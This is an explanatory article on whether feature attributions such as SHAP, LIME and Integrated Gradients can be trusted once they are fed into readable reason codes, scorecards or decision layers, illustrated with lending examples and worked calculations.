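# Can feature attributions from a black-box model be trusted as explanations inside an interpretable system?

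## What does it mean to attach feature attributions to an interpretable system?

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number that measures how much it contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. If a model rates a loan applicant as a high risk, the attribution might attribute most of the rating to the applicant's debts, a little to a short credit history and nothing to income. Researchers developed attributions mainly for models that people cannot interpret directly. Practitioners often try SHAP, the best-known method, first on such a model, according to *Rule of Thumb* (2026), a paper on explaining AI systems from partial information.

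Some organisations only show feature attributions to a person. Others feed them into a second piece of software that anyone can read, such as a set of rules, a scorecard or a table of standard phrases. The resulting system has an opaque part that makes the prediction and a readable part that presents the reasons, connected only by the attributions. People who read the reasons therefore rely on the attributions, usually without seeing them.

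### A lender's system, piece by piece

A lender's risk model might combine several thousand decision trees. A loan officer can see the application that goes in and the score that comes out, but nobody at the lender can follow the arithmetic in between, so the model is a *black box*. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for two kinds of model: functions too complicated for any human to comprehend, and functions that a company keeps secret. A lender who buys scores from an outside vendor may have both problems.

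The lender keeps the model. Its engineers enclose it in software that reruns the model on altered copies of each refused application, uses the outputs to compute how much each feature contributed, and passes on the list. The result is a *wrapped model*, in which the black box is unchanged and produces the same scores as it would without the software. *CredWise* (2026), a framework for assessing credit risk, works in roughly this way. It computes SHAP values for the output of a tree-based model and treats them as evidence about the model, not as causal claims about how borrowers behave.

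The list then goes to the *transparent layer*, the readable part of the system. For this lender, that is a table that pairs each of the model's features with a phrase. The software sorts the contributions, takes the few that counted most against the applicant, and prints the matching phrases, called *reason codes*, in the refusal letter. US law requires lenders to give accurate reasons, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes sample phrases from the regulation, such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Anyone could check the table in an afternoon. But it holds no information about how the model works, so if the attribution is wrong, the applicant gets a clearly worded but wrong reason.

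An attribution of this sort is a *post-hoc explanation*, because a separate procedure computes it after the model is trained. A person reads a *built-in explanation* directly from the computation that produces the output. Lenders have long had these too. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a conventional scorecard, in which each category of a characteristic such as past delinquency has its own contribution, and the contributions add up to the score. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that people can read in this way.

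In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo used feature attributions to produce the stated reasons for declining a credit applicant. They simulated the records of 50,000 credit-card customers, trained a neural network on ten features, and declined anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeded 25 percent. They compared one declined applicant, whose predicted chance was 29.4 percent, with a made-up approved applicant at the 75th percentile on every feature, whose predicted chance was 1.6 percent. They then divided the gap between the two predictions, which was 3.24 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default), among the ten features. They attributed 1.93 of the gap, about 60 percent, to the applicant's short credit history and 1.01 to the number of credit inquiries in the past year. Since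 several features measured nearly the same thing, they merged the ten into five groups and repeated the calculation, which attributed 59 percent to credit history and 36 percent to inquiries, and they used those two as the stated reasons.

The made-up applicant in that calculation is the *reference*, the input or population against which an attribution compares the case at hand. The choice of reference can change which reason comes first, even when the applicant and the model stay the same. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, an applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of their available revolving credit. When the reference was a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most. When the reference was passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27 percent of their credit on average, revolving credit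 use contributed most.

### How the numbers come about

Much of the literature concerns three methods. Below, f is the model, x is the input to explain, x′ is the reference, and φᵢ is the number a method assigns to feature i.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The intuition is that even a very crooked function can look almost straight over a small enough stretch. LIME makes many copies of the input with some features altered at random, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a simple model g to the answers, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. Usually g is a weighted sum of a few features, and its coefficients are the attribution. Formally, LIME looks for the g that minimises

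L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ records which features each copy keeps. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as z gets further from x, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short enough to read. LIME needs no access to the model beyond its outputs on altered inputs.

This can be enough to reveal a flaw in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out examples, and LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. But LIME's copies of the input are random, so two runs on the same input can return different numbers. The *stability* of an explanation is how little it changes when something that should not matter changes.

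SHAP comes from a problem in game theory, where several players earn a sum together and someone has to divide it. Lloyd Shapley's answer, from 1953, was to let the players arrive one at a time, credit each with whatever the total gains on their arrival, and average over every possible order. With features as the players, the *Shapley value* of feature i out of n is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

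Here S runs over every group of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output with only the features in S switched on. The fraction is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the theorem that justifies the formula, which is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes v gets nothing, and the shares for a combination of two games are the same combination of each game's shares.

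The theorem takes v as given, but most models have no built-in way to leave out a feature, so someone has to decide how to represent a missing one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines v(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the applicant's values for the features in S. Another version, which *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls Baseline Shapley, gives each missing feature its value in the reference. Nair and colleagues used this version.

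Shapley methods compute the model's output, or average output, with many different groups of features switched on. An exact Baseline Shapley calculation takes 2ⁿ evaluations for n features, or more than a million for twenty features, so software often estimates the values from a sample. One estimator uses LIME's regression, which Lundberg and Lee proved returns Shapley values if it has no penalty and uses a particular set of weights.

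Many of the inputs in such a calculation combine one person's debts with another person's credit history and resemble no applicant the lender has seen. Nair and colleagues warn that a model is unreliable on these *off-data inputs*. Their remedy was to merge correlated features.

The third method, Integrated Gradients, is the work of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It moves from the reference to the actual input in a straight line, with all features changing together, and adds up how steeply the output responds to each feature along the way:

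φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The gradient at the endpoint alone is not enough, because it can be zero even when debt has raised the score, if the score levels off before debt reaches the applicant's value. Integrated Gradients needs more access than the other two methods, since the model must have gradients and someone must be able to compute them. That rules out tree ensembles like the lender's. On a neural network it takes little compute, usually 20 to 300 gradient computations.

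Shapley values and Integrated Gradients share a property that goes by the name of *completeness*. The attributions sum to the model's output minus its output at the reference:

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

SHAP replaces f(x′) with the average output over the population. LIME with its usual settings does not guarantee completeness, as Lundberg and Lee point out. Sarpong and Commey call completeness the closest thing the field has to a universal target, and it does stop a method from leaving out part of the score or adding to it. But it constrains only the sum of the attributions. If the gap is 6 points, splits of 6 and 0 and of 106 and −100 are both complete.

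### A Shapley calculation by hand

Shrink the lender's model to two features. D is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 otherwise, L is 1 if the applicant has a record of late payments and 0 otherwise, and

Risk = 2D + L + 3DL

High debt alone adds 2 points and late payments alone add 1. The last term adds 3 more when both are present. The applicant has both, so the input is (1,1) and the risk is 6. The reference is (0,0), an applicant with neither, whose risk is 0.

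Two features can be switched on in two orders. If we switch on debt first, the risk rises from 0 to 2, and adding late payments then raises it to 6. If we switch on late payments first, the risk rises from 0 to 1, and adding debt then raises it to 6.

| Order | Credit to D | Credit to L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt first | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments first | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 |

D gets 3.5 and L gets 2.5, which sum to 6, as completeness requires. The transparent layer prints "high debt" first and "late payments" second.

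D gets 2 of its 3.5 points from its own term and 1.5 from the joint term, while L gets 1 from its own term and 1.5 from the joint term. The calculation therefore splits the 3 joint points equally, though nothing in the model requires this. The model adds those points only when both conditions hold, so they belong to the pair. The equal split comes from the convention that interchangeable features get equal shares, which is sensible for dividing money among players and perhaps for dividing risk among features.

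Integrated Gradients is another convention. On this model it happens to agree with Shapley if D and L can take values between 0 and 1. The methods differ on an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a reference of (0,0) and an input of (1,3). Shapley gives each feature half of the output, while Integrated Gradients gives all of it to the first feature, because that feature is the smaller one along the whole path from reference to input. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, call a preference for one over the other "somewhat subjective".

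LIME's attributions for the lending model depend on how fast its weights fall off with distance from the applicant. Suppose we fit LIME without the penalty on all four possible inputs. The applicant gets weight 1, each copy with one feature altered gets ½, and the copy with both altered gets ¼. The best straight-line fit then has coefficients of 4 for debt and 3 for late payments, which sum to 7 although the gap is 6. Debt still comes first, so the letter would not change, but a scorecard that used the coefficients would.

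Changing the reference also changes the Shapley values. If we compare the applicant with someone who also has high debt but pays on time, D gets 0 and L gets 4, so the letter no longer mentions "high debt." These values correctly answer a different question, which is what sets this applicant apart from other people with high debt.

### Three claims a reader may take away

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a paper on how explanations come about, observes that a rejected loan applicant wants to know why the decision was made, whether it was fair and what could change it. A letter citing "high debt" can seem to answer all three questions. The reader may take it to mean that the model used debt to compute its score, that less debt would have lowered the score, or that debt was a good reason to refuse. An attribution does not specify which of these claims it is meant to support, and each claim needs its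 own evidence.

The claim about what the model used concerns *faithfulness*, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Anyone can check the claim in the two-feature model because D appears in the formula. A real black box has no readable formula, and completeness doesn't show which features the model used. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the model's output depends on only one feature, but a second feature is correlated with it in the data. For a rare case in which both features take an unusually high value, the original, averaging form of SHAP splits the credit equally between them. Sundararajan and Najmi also found unused features receiving credit on real data, with a linear model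 that predicted diabetes progression from ten features and ignored seven of them. The averaging method gave the ignored features non-zero attributions, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

Testing the claim about what would change the output requires rerunning the model on a changed input. In the worked example, removing the debt lowers the risk from 6 to 1, a fall of 5, although its attribution is 3.5. Removing the late payments lowers the risk from 6 to 2, a fall of 4, although their attribution is 2.5. Both measures rank the two reasons in the same order here, but the rankings can differ. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant for whom a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds, but only in combination, while delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5 on their own. Splitting the 4 equally gives the first two factors 2 each, so a letter with room for two reasons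 would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would have lowered the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to look for it.

Even a perfect rerun of the model shows only the effect of changing a number on the application, but an applicant who acts to change that number may change others too. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone who takes a better-paid job to raise their income also resets their length of employment, which the same model may count against them. Advice to an applicant therefore needs evidence about how the features change together in real life, as well as evidence about the model.

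Testing the model cannot settle whether the decision was justified. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a distinction between an explanation, which describes how a system arrived at its prediction, and a justification, which gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct. In law, according to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a justification must also show why the decision was right and just, and identifying the main factors behind it is only part of that. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says of LIME and SHAP specifically that feature contributions do not automatically amount to a legal or ethical justification. For the lender, the relevant evidence would include whether debt predicts default among people like this applicant, whether the applicant's record was accurate, and whether the law permits the lender to consider debt. An accurate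 attribution can even count against the decision. If it showed that the largest contribution came from the applicant's religion, the refusal would be illegal.

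## How does an explanation built into a model differ from one computed afterwards?

In an additive model, the numbers that explain a score are the numbers that the model adds up to produce it. The model has the form

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where b is a constant and each function fᵢ depends on one feature. A scorecard is an additive model in which every fᵢ is a short table of points. Newer kinds allow any curve: an explainable boosting machine builds each curve out of many small decision trees, and a neural additive model uses a small neural network for each feature. With any of them, a loan officer could plot the curves, look up an applicant's value on each one and recover the score with a pocket calculator.

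Suppose the lender's two-feature model had no joint term, so that Risk = 2D + L. An applicant with high debt and late payments scores 3, with 2 points from debt and 1 from late payments. A Shapley calculation against an applicant with neither problem also gives 2 and 1, because each feature adds the same amount whichever comes first. For any model that sums a separate term for each feature, Baseline Shapley returns fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), the applicant's term minus the reference's. The letter would therefore be the same whether the lender read the terms or computed an attribution.

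Interactions break this match. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, write a more general additive model as

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T)

where each T is a group of one or more features with a term of its own. The lender's original formula, Risk = 2D + L + 3DL, has this form. Its built-in explanation for the applicant with both problems is 2 points for debt, 1 for late payments and 3 for the combination, whereas the Shapley values were 3.5 and 2.5. A model with the formula Risk = 3.5D + 2.5L, in which the features do not interact at all, would get exactly the same attribution for this applicant. Yet paying off the debt would lower the risk by 3.5 points in that model and by 5 in the lender's.

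A wrapped model can also fail in a way that an additive model cannot. Suppose an engineer swaps two columns in the attribution software by mistake. The black box still gives the applicant a 6 and the lender still refuses, but the letter lists the wrong reasons. Checking scores against later defaults would not reveal the mistake, since no score has changed. If the engineer swapped two terms in an additive model, the scores would change, and the lender might notice its predictions getting worse. Neither design protects against a misprint in the table of reason codes.

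### Rudin's argument and a reply to it

Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that matched everything the black box computes would equal the black box, making the original unnecessary. But people ask for an explanation because they cannot follow the original, so the explanation must differ from it. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong has little reason to rely on it in any of them.

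An explanation model can match the original model's outputs and still misrepresent how it works, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS uses only those two factors.

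Rudin's remaining premise is that a court usually doesn't have to accept doubtful explanations to get much better predictions. Rudin argues that, on structured data with meaningful features, complex models often don't perform significantly differently from much simpler ones. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors as input, and Rudin reports that three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest equally well. If the premises hold, a high-stakes decision should rest on an interpretable model, because a black box gives unreliable explanations and is little or no more accurate.

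The argument about faithfulness depends on what counts as an explanation. Rudin means a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. LIME's straight-line fit matches this description, but Shapley values don't. The values 3.5 and 2.5 are the exact average amounts that debt and late payments add over the two possible orders. They are not predictions about other applicants, so they cannot be wrong about them.

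Refaeli and colleagues study a clearer example of this, an explanation that names a *sufficient* set of features. A set is sufficient if no permitted change to the other features can alter the decision while those in the set keep their actual values. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with 2 or more risk points. High debt is then sufficient on its own, since the risk is 2 without late payments and 6 with them. Late payments are not sufficient, because without high debt they give a risk of only 1. The explanation "High debt was enough for a refusal, whatever the payment record" is shorter than the formula and can be worked out after training, and it is always true. Verification software can prove such statements for neural networks.

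Rudin's first step therefore holds for explanations that imitate a model, but not for exact answers to narrower questions. Rudin nearly concedes this when she observes that many explanation methods compute useful summary statistics of a model's predictions and proposes calling them that. The remaining objection is that people can misread these statistics, since an applicant who sees "high debt" in a refusal letter cannot know which question it answers. When software estimates Shapley values from a sample, even the answer to the narrower question is approximate.

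### Do interpretable models still match black boxes?

The premise about accuracy is an empirical one, and the competition has changed since Rudin wrote. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared both kinds of model on four collections of classification datasets, with at most 1,600 training rows each. One of the black boxes was TabICLv2, a *tabular foundation model*, which takes the labelled rows of a new table as context and makes predictions without any further training. Their mean accuracies, in percent, include these:

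| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Neural additive model | 82.7 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 80.8 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The explainable boosting machine matches boosted trees on two collections and trails them by one or two points on the others. That is close to what Rudin claimed, although logistic regression, one of the simple models Rudin named, trails the trees by 4 to 9 points. The foundation model beats the explainable boosting machine by 1.4 to 5.1 points. The explainable boosting machine did worse at predicting quantities. On 119 such datasets, its average error was 0.601, compared with 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.479 for TabICLv2.

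The size of the gap depends on the data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. The limit of 1,600 rows may therefore have favoured them. *XNNTab* (2025) introduced an interpretable neural network and compared it with XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. XGBoost had the best F1 score on six of seven datasets, but the interpretable network came within 0.02 of it on all but one. Logistic regression did far worse on some datasets, scoring 0.22 on one where XGBoost scored 0.64.

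Choosing an interpretable model also takes some trial and error. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were reliably the best at predicting quantities. For classification, the task a lender faces, the researchers found no stable ranking and no useful way to predict the best method from a dataset's characteristics.

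Leaderboards can make the gap look larger than it is. TabArena ranks methods on 51 datasets by Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head wins. In *Thinking in Depth* (2026), the foundation model TabFM tops this ranking with 1883 points, while the best linear model has 1033. In *TabAbax* (2026), a later ranking of 99 methods, the foundation model Kumo-Tabular reaches 1957. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead corresponds to winning 91 percent of comparisons. TabFM leads the linear model by 850 points, so it should win almost every time. But Elo counts a win by 0.1 percentage points the same as a win by 10, and a lender deciding whether to give up a readable model needs to know the margin.

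On this evidence, a lender with modest data who would otherwise use boosted trees may give up very little by choosing a good additive model, and one who would otherwise use a foundation model may give up a few points. Rudin would object that these comparisons hold the dataset fixed and so leave out the most important advantage of an interpretable model, which is that people can repair the data after reading the model. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a static dataset, while interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

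### What a readable formula leaves open

A built-in explanation is correct about its own model, but another model might have served equally well. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared algorithms for fitting additive models and found that equally accurate models can contain different or even contradictory terms. Researchers call a group of models that perform about equally well a *Rashomon set*. For example, if two features A and B are nearly always equal, the formulas 2A, 2B and A + B make nearly the same predictions, but a lender using 2A would name A in its rejection letter and a lender using 2B would name B. Both letters are faithful to the models behind them, but neither establishes which feature matters in the world. Chang and colleagues also found that additive models that use only a few features can miss patterns in the data and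 treat rare groups unfairly, so a shorter explanation isn't always better.

An attribution can sometimes reveal more about the data than a built-in explanation does. Eisenberg and colleagues ran four synthetic tasks in which they knew which features had generated each label, and let each method pick that number of features. On a score from 0 to 1 for picking the right ones, the explainable boosting machine averaged 0.46, while LIME, applied to TabICLv2, averaged 0.71. The score measures how well each method found the features behind the labels, not how faithfully it described its model, which the boosting machine's additive terms do by construction. But a biologist looking for risk genes may learn more from a stronger model, even if the explanation of it is imperfect.

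Some systems are readable only at their last step. The model that Eisenberg and colleagues propose makes each prediction with a linear formula, whose terms sum exactly to the score, and comes within 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points of TabICLv2 in accuracy. The system uses TabICLv2 to find the training rows most similar to the new case, then fits the formula to TabICLv2's own predictions on those rows. A feature with a coefficient of zero can therefore still affect the score by changing which rows the system selects. In a faster variant, every coefficient was zero for 44 percent of the real cases they examined. The formula still gave the exact score for those cases but attributed none of it to any feature, because all the differences between their scores came from the opaque part of the system.

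Even a fully additive model needs further computation to answer some questions. For example, an applicant might want the smallest set of facts that was sufficient for the refusal. In a model without interactions, the most each feature can shift the score does not depend on the others, so software can measure these amounts separately and work out which features it must keep. The number of verification checks grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Once features interact, the effect of letting one vary depends on which others may vary too. Refaeli and colleagues proved that interactions among even a small, fixed number of features make the search as hard, in the worst case, as it is for an unrestricted neural network. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, so under standard assumptions the number of checks can grow exponentially.

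They also found two ways to make the problem manageable. If the interactions link features only within small, separate clusters, software can treat each cluster as a single feature and still find the smallest sufficient set. If the clusters overlap too much, the lender can ask for a stronger guarantee that is easier to check. For example, if income appears in two terms of the model, the refusal must hold even when one term uses a high income and the other a low one, though no real applicant has both. Any set that passes this test is sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may include more features than necessary.

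Refaeli and colleagues tried both approaches on nine tabular datasets, using models with interactions between pairs of features. With separate clusters, their method found smaller sets on average than two simpler search procedures on every dataset. On a dataset of German credit applicants, its sets contained an average of 31 percent of the features, compared with 66 and 55 percent for the simpler procedures, and took about three and a half minutes each to find. The guarantee in these experiments covered only small changes to the omitted features. A letter based on it could tell an applicant that slightly different values for those features would not have changed the refusal, but it could not rule out that larger changes would have.

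### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Additive models need features that mean something to a reader, which a single pixel or word fragment usually does not. A *concept bottleneck model* creates such features on the way to the prediction. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the original design, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, as two functions in sequence:

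x → c → y

The first function is a neural network that turns the input x into scores c for concepts that people have named. The second, usually a weighted sum, turns the scores into the prediction y. If a lender used such a model to read bank statements, the concepts might include "steady income" and "frequent overdrafts". Someone would have to label each training statement with these concepts and with whether the customer defaulted. Training penalises concept scores that disagree with the labels and predictions that disagree with the outcomes. For a new applicant, a loan officer can see how many points "steady income" contributed, correct the score if it is wrong, and recalculate the risk.

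The officer cannot see how the network arrived at the score, and the score may contain more information than its name suggests. The labels push the score for "steady income" towards 1 or 0, but its exact value can still vary, say between 0.92 and 0.97. If an applicant's neighbourhood helps to predict default, training can lead the network to encode the neighbourhood in that variation and so pass it on to the second function. This is *leakage*. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. In the loan case, the formula might correctly attribute 2 points to the "steady income" score, and that name would appear in the letter, though part of the 2 points came from the neighbourhood. Changing the score would have exactly the effect that the attribution predicts, so the leakage could not be detected by testing the numbers alone.

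Koh and colleagues' remedy was to train the first function separately and train the second on the correct concept labels instead of the network's scores. The second function then cannot learn from hidden information. This addresses leakage, but the listed concepts must still be enough to make a good prediction.

### An additive layer inside a language model

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built a concept bottleneck into a language model with 8 billion parameters, called Steerling-8B. A language model produces text by giving every possible next piece, or *token*, a score. Just before that step, an ordinary model has a long list of numbers, h, that nobody can read. Steerling-8B rebuilds h as a sum of three parts: k̂, which comes from named concepts, û, which comes from unnamed concepts that the model forms in training, and a remainder ε. The final step is linear, so the score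 of a token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Here W_y is the list of weights for that token. The split is exact, and the first two parts divide further into a contribution from each concept. The names come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Madsen and colleagues compiled it by having software tag millions of documents. The model also has three times as many unnamed concepts.

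They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* means that the attribution predicts, within a stated tolerance, the effect of intervening on the model, for instance by hiding a word or changing a concept's score. *Validity* means that training prepared the model for the altered states those interventions create, so inputs unlike the training data violate it.

The concept layer satisfies agreement exactly, since changing a concept's score there shifts the output by the amount the formula gives. For validity, Madsen and colleagues rely on training the model to fill in randomly masked tokens, which makes a masked word a familiar input that stands for missing information. The mask is therefore a better reference for attributions to input words than a blank or a random word.

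The attributions to input words are still weaker than those to concepts. Madsen and colleagues compute them with Integrated Gradients, along a path from the mask to the actual word. Training covers both ends of that path but not the points in between, which are numerical blends of a mask and a word that masking never produces. Integrated Gradients also doesn't generally give the effect of hiding a single word, which is how Madsen and colleagues define an input's contribution.

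Steerling-8B performs respectably for the compute used to train it. It averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA 2 7B at 48.2 and DeepSeek 7B at 49.3, but behind LLaMA 3 8B at 60.0 and OLMo 2 7B at 67.3. Madsen and colleagues estimate that these rivals used 2 to 16 times as much compute. After they tuned Steerling-8B to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 percent on six benchmarks, while the tuned LLaMA 3 8B averaged 55.4. The rivals also differ from Steerling-8B in data and design, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues got better evidence by training smaller models with and without the layer. Across a thousandfold range of compute, they found that adding the layer caused a small, fixed shift in how performance scaled, with no penalty that grew with compute.

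Much of each output may still come from parts without names. After instruction tuning, named and unnamed concepts together supplied 89 percent of the output by magnitude, and the remainder supplied 11 percent. The 89 percent is not broken down into named and unnamed concepts, and each token can draw on up to 128 unnamed concepts but only 32 named ones. The two groups also overlap, and a measure of the information they share, which should be low, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning. A reader who sees a modest contribution from a concept such as "medical advice" therefore can't rule out that unnamed concepts contributed more of the same information. Madsen and colleagues considered removing the remainder but kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it. They do not claim that the whole model is understandable, and the network that computes h is as opaque as any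 other.

### A Bayesian network between the text and the decision

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, keeps the language model unchanged but does not let it make the decision. Leonelli shares Rudin's objections to explanations computed afterwards and adds that they are unstable, but thinks Rudin's remedy no longer fits many institutions because a decision tree cannot replace a language model. In the proposed system, the language model only reads documents and fills in a fixed set of variables. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on the others, then computes the conclusion. Experts and legal authorities draw up the diagram in advance, so anyone can inspect the reasoning before the system handles any cases.

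Leonelli illustrates the design with an imaginary application for a state benefit. The language model classifies the applicant as unemployed with high confidence but also detects weak signs of regular income. The network links employment to income, so it flags the combination as unlikely, and the language model rechecks the bank statements and other evidence of income. It now finds that the applicant has no regular income. The network combines this with residency and contribution records and puts the probability of eligibility at 0.87. The readable part of this system makes the decision, unlike a reason-code table attached to a wrapped model, so an applicant who disputes one variable is disputing something that determined the result. Leonelli has not built the system, and the probabilities are illustrative.

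The step from text to variables remains opaque. One phrase can refer to two variables, and several phrases can mean the same thing. A language model's confidence also applies to its next word, not to whether an applicant is unemployed. Leonelli suggests treating each reading as evidence that shifts the network's probabilities without fixing them, so that the network can reduce the effect of an implausible reading. Leonelli considers converting one kind of probability into the other an unsolved problem.

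The consistency check will not catch every misreading. If the language model regularly misses the wording that signals a certain condition, the network could come to treat the condition as more likely when the wording is absent, and nothing in its structure would reveal the error. Leonelli warns that officials may give such a result extra authority because the record behind it looks orderly. But unlike someone who receives a list of attributions, an applicant wrongly recorded as "employed" can spot the error without knowing how the language model reached it, because the record describes their own life.

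## What happens to an attribution when a transparent layer takes it in?

The lender's table of reason codes has no influence on the decision, because the black box has already refused the applicant by the time the table receives the attributions. A transparent layer can also affect the decision, either by computing it from the attributions or by deciding some applications itself and sending the rest to the black box. An applicant may see a decision with a readable reason in all three cases, but could verify different things in each.

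A *reporting layer*, like the reason-code table, turns attributions into reasons for a decision the black box has made. A reader with the list of attributions can check that the layer sorted it correctly and printed the right phrases, but nothing in the layer shows how the list relates to the refusal.

A *deciding layer* computes the decision from the attributions. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose debt contributes 2 points or more to the risk. A reader can trace a refusal back to the attributions, and the stated reason did produce the decision, since a contribution below 2 points would have led to an approval. But the reader still can't tell whether "debt contributed 2.4 points" is true of the black box. If it is false, the applicant has lost a loan because of it, which is worse than getting an inaccurate letter.

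Some layers would make the same decision even if the attribution were badly wrong. For example, a layer might add up all the contributions and refuse any applicant whose total is above a limit. Completeness fixes that total however the method splits it among the features, so the layer's agreement with the black box on every application is not evidence that the split is right.

In a *hybrid model*, readable rules decide the cases they cover and the black box decides the rest. Cases decided by a rule don't need an attribution, because the rule is already an explanation.

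| Arrangement | What a reader can check | What stays unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting layer | That the stated reasons match the attributions | Whether the attributions match the black box that made the decision |
| Deciding layer | That the decision follows from the attributions | Whether the attributions match the black box they describe |
| Hybrid model | The whole decision, if a rule applies | The black box's decision, if no rule applies |

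### Thresholds, groups and signs

Most transparent layers do only simple arithmetic, but small choices in that arithmetic can change the result. Suppose a rule prints "high debt" if debt contributes at least 2.0 points. If the software estimates contributions by sampling, two runs on the same applicant might return 1.9 and 2.1. The rule would then print the phrase only after the second run. An auditor checking either run would find that the layer had applied its rule correctly.

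The risk of such a reversal depends on how close the contribution is to the threshold. If the exact value is 2.05 and the estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 31 percent of runs will fall below the threshold of 2.0. Taking a hundred times as many samples would cut the standard deviation to 0.01 and nearly eliminate these reversals. More samples would not help if the lender had chosen an unsuitable reference, because the estimates would converge on the wrong number. The lender could also treat values between 1.8 and 2.2 as uncertain, so that most reruns would at worst change a definite answer into an uncertain one. Someone would then have to decide what the letter should say about uncertain reasons.

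Groups cause a different problem. Suppose income contributes 3.0 to an applicant's risk, and the balances on three credit cards contribute 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The top reason depends on how the layer treats the balances:

| Treatment of the balances | Income | Card balances | Top reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | 3.0 | 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 | Income |
| Added together | 3.0 | 3.3 | Card balances |
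| Averaged | 3.0 | 1.1 | Income |

The applicant, the black box and the attributions are the same in every row. Adding the attributions within a group preserves completeness and does not rank card debt lower merely because the lender's database stores it in three columns. But it favours large groups, so ten trivial features can outrank one important one.

Adding the Shapley values of the features in a group also doesn't give the same result as treating the group as a single player and repeating the calculation, as the Wells Fargo researchers did. Suppose three features add 3 points of risk when all are present and nothing otherwise. Each gets 1 point, so if the layer adds the values of two of them, the pair gets 2 and the remaining feature gets 1. If the pair counts as one player from the start, each of the two players gets 1.5.

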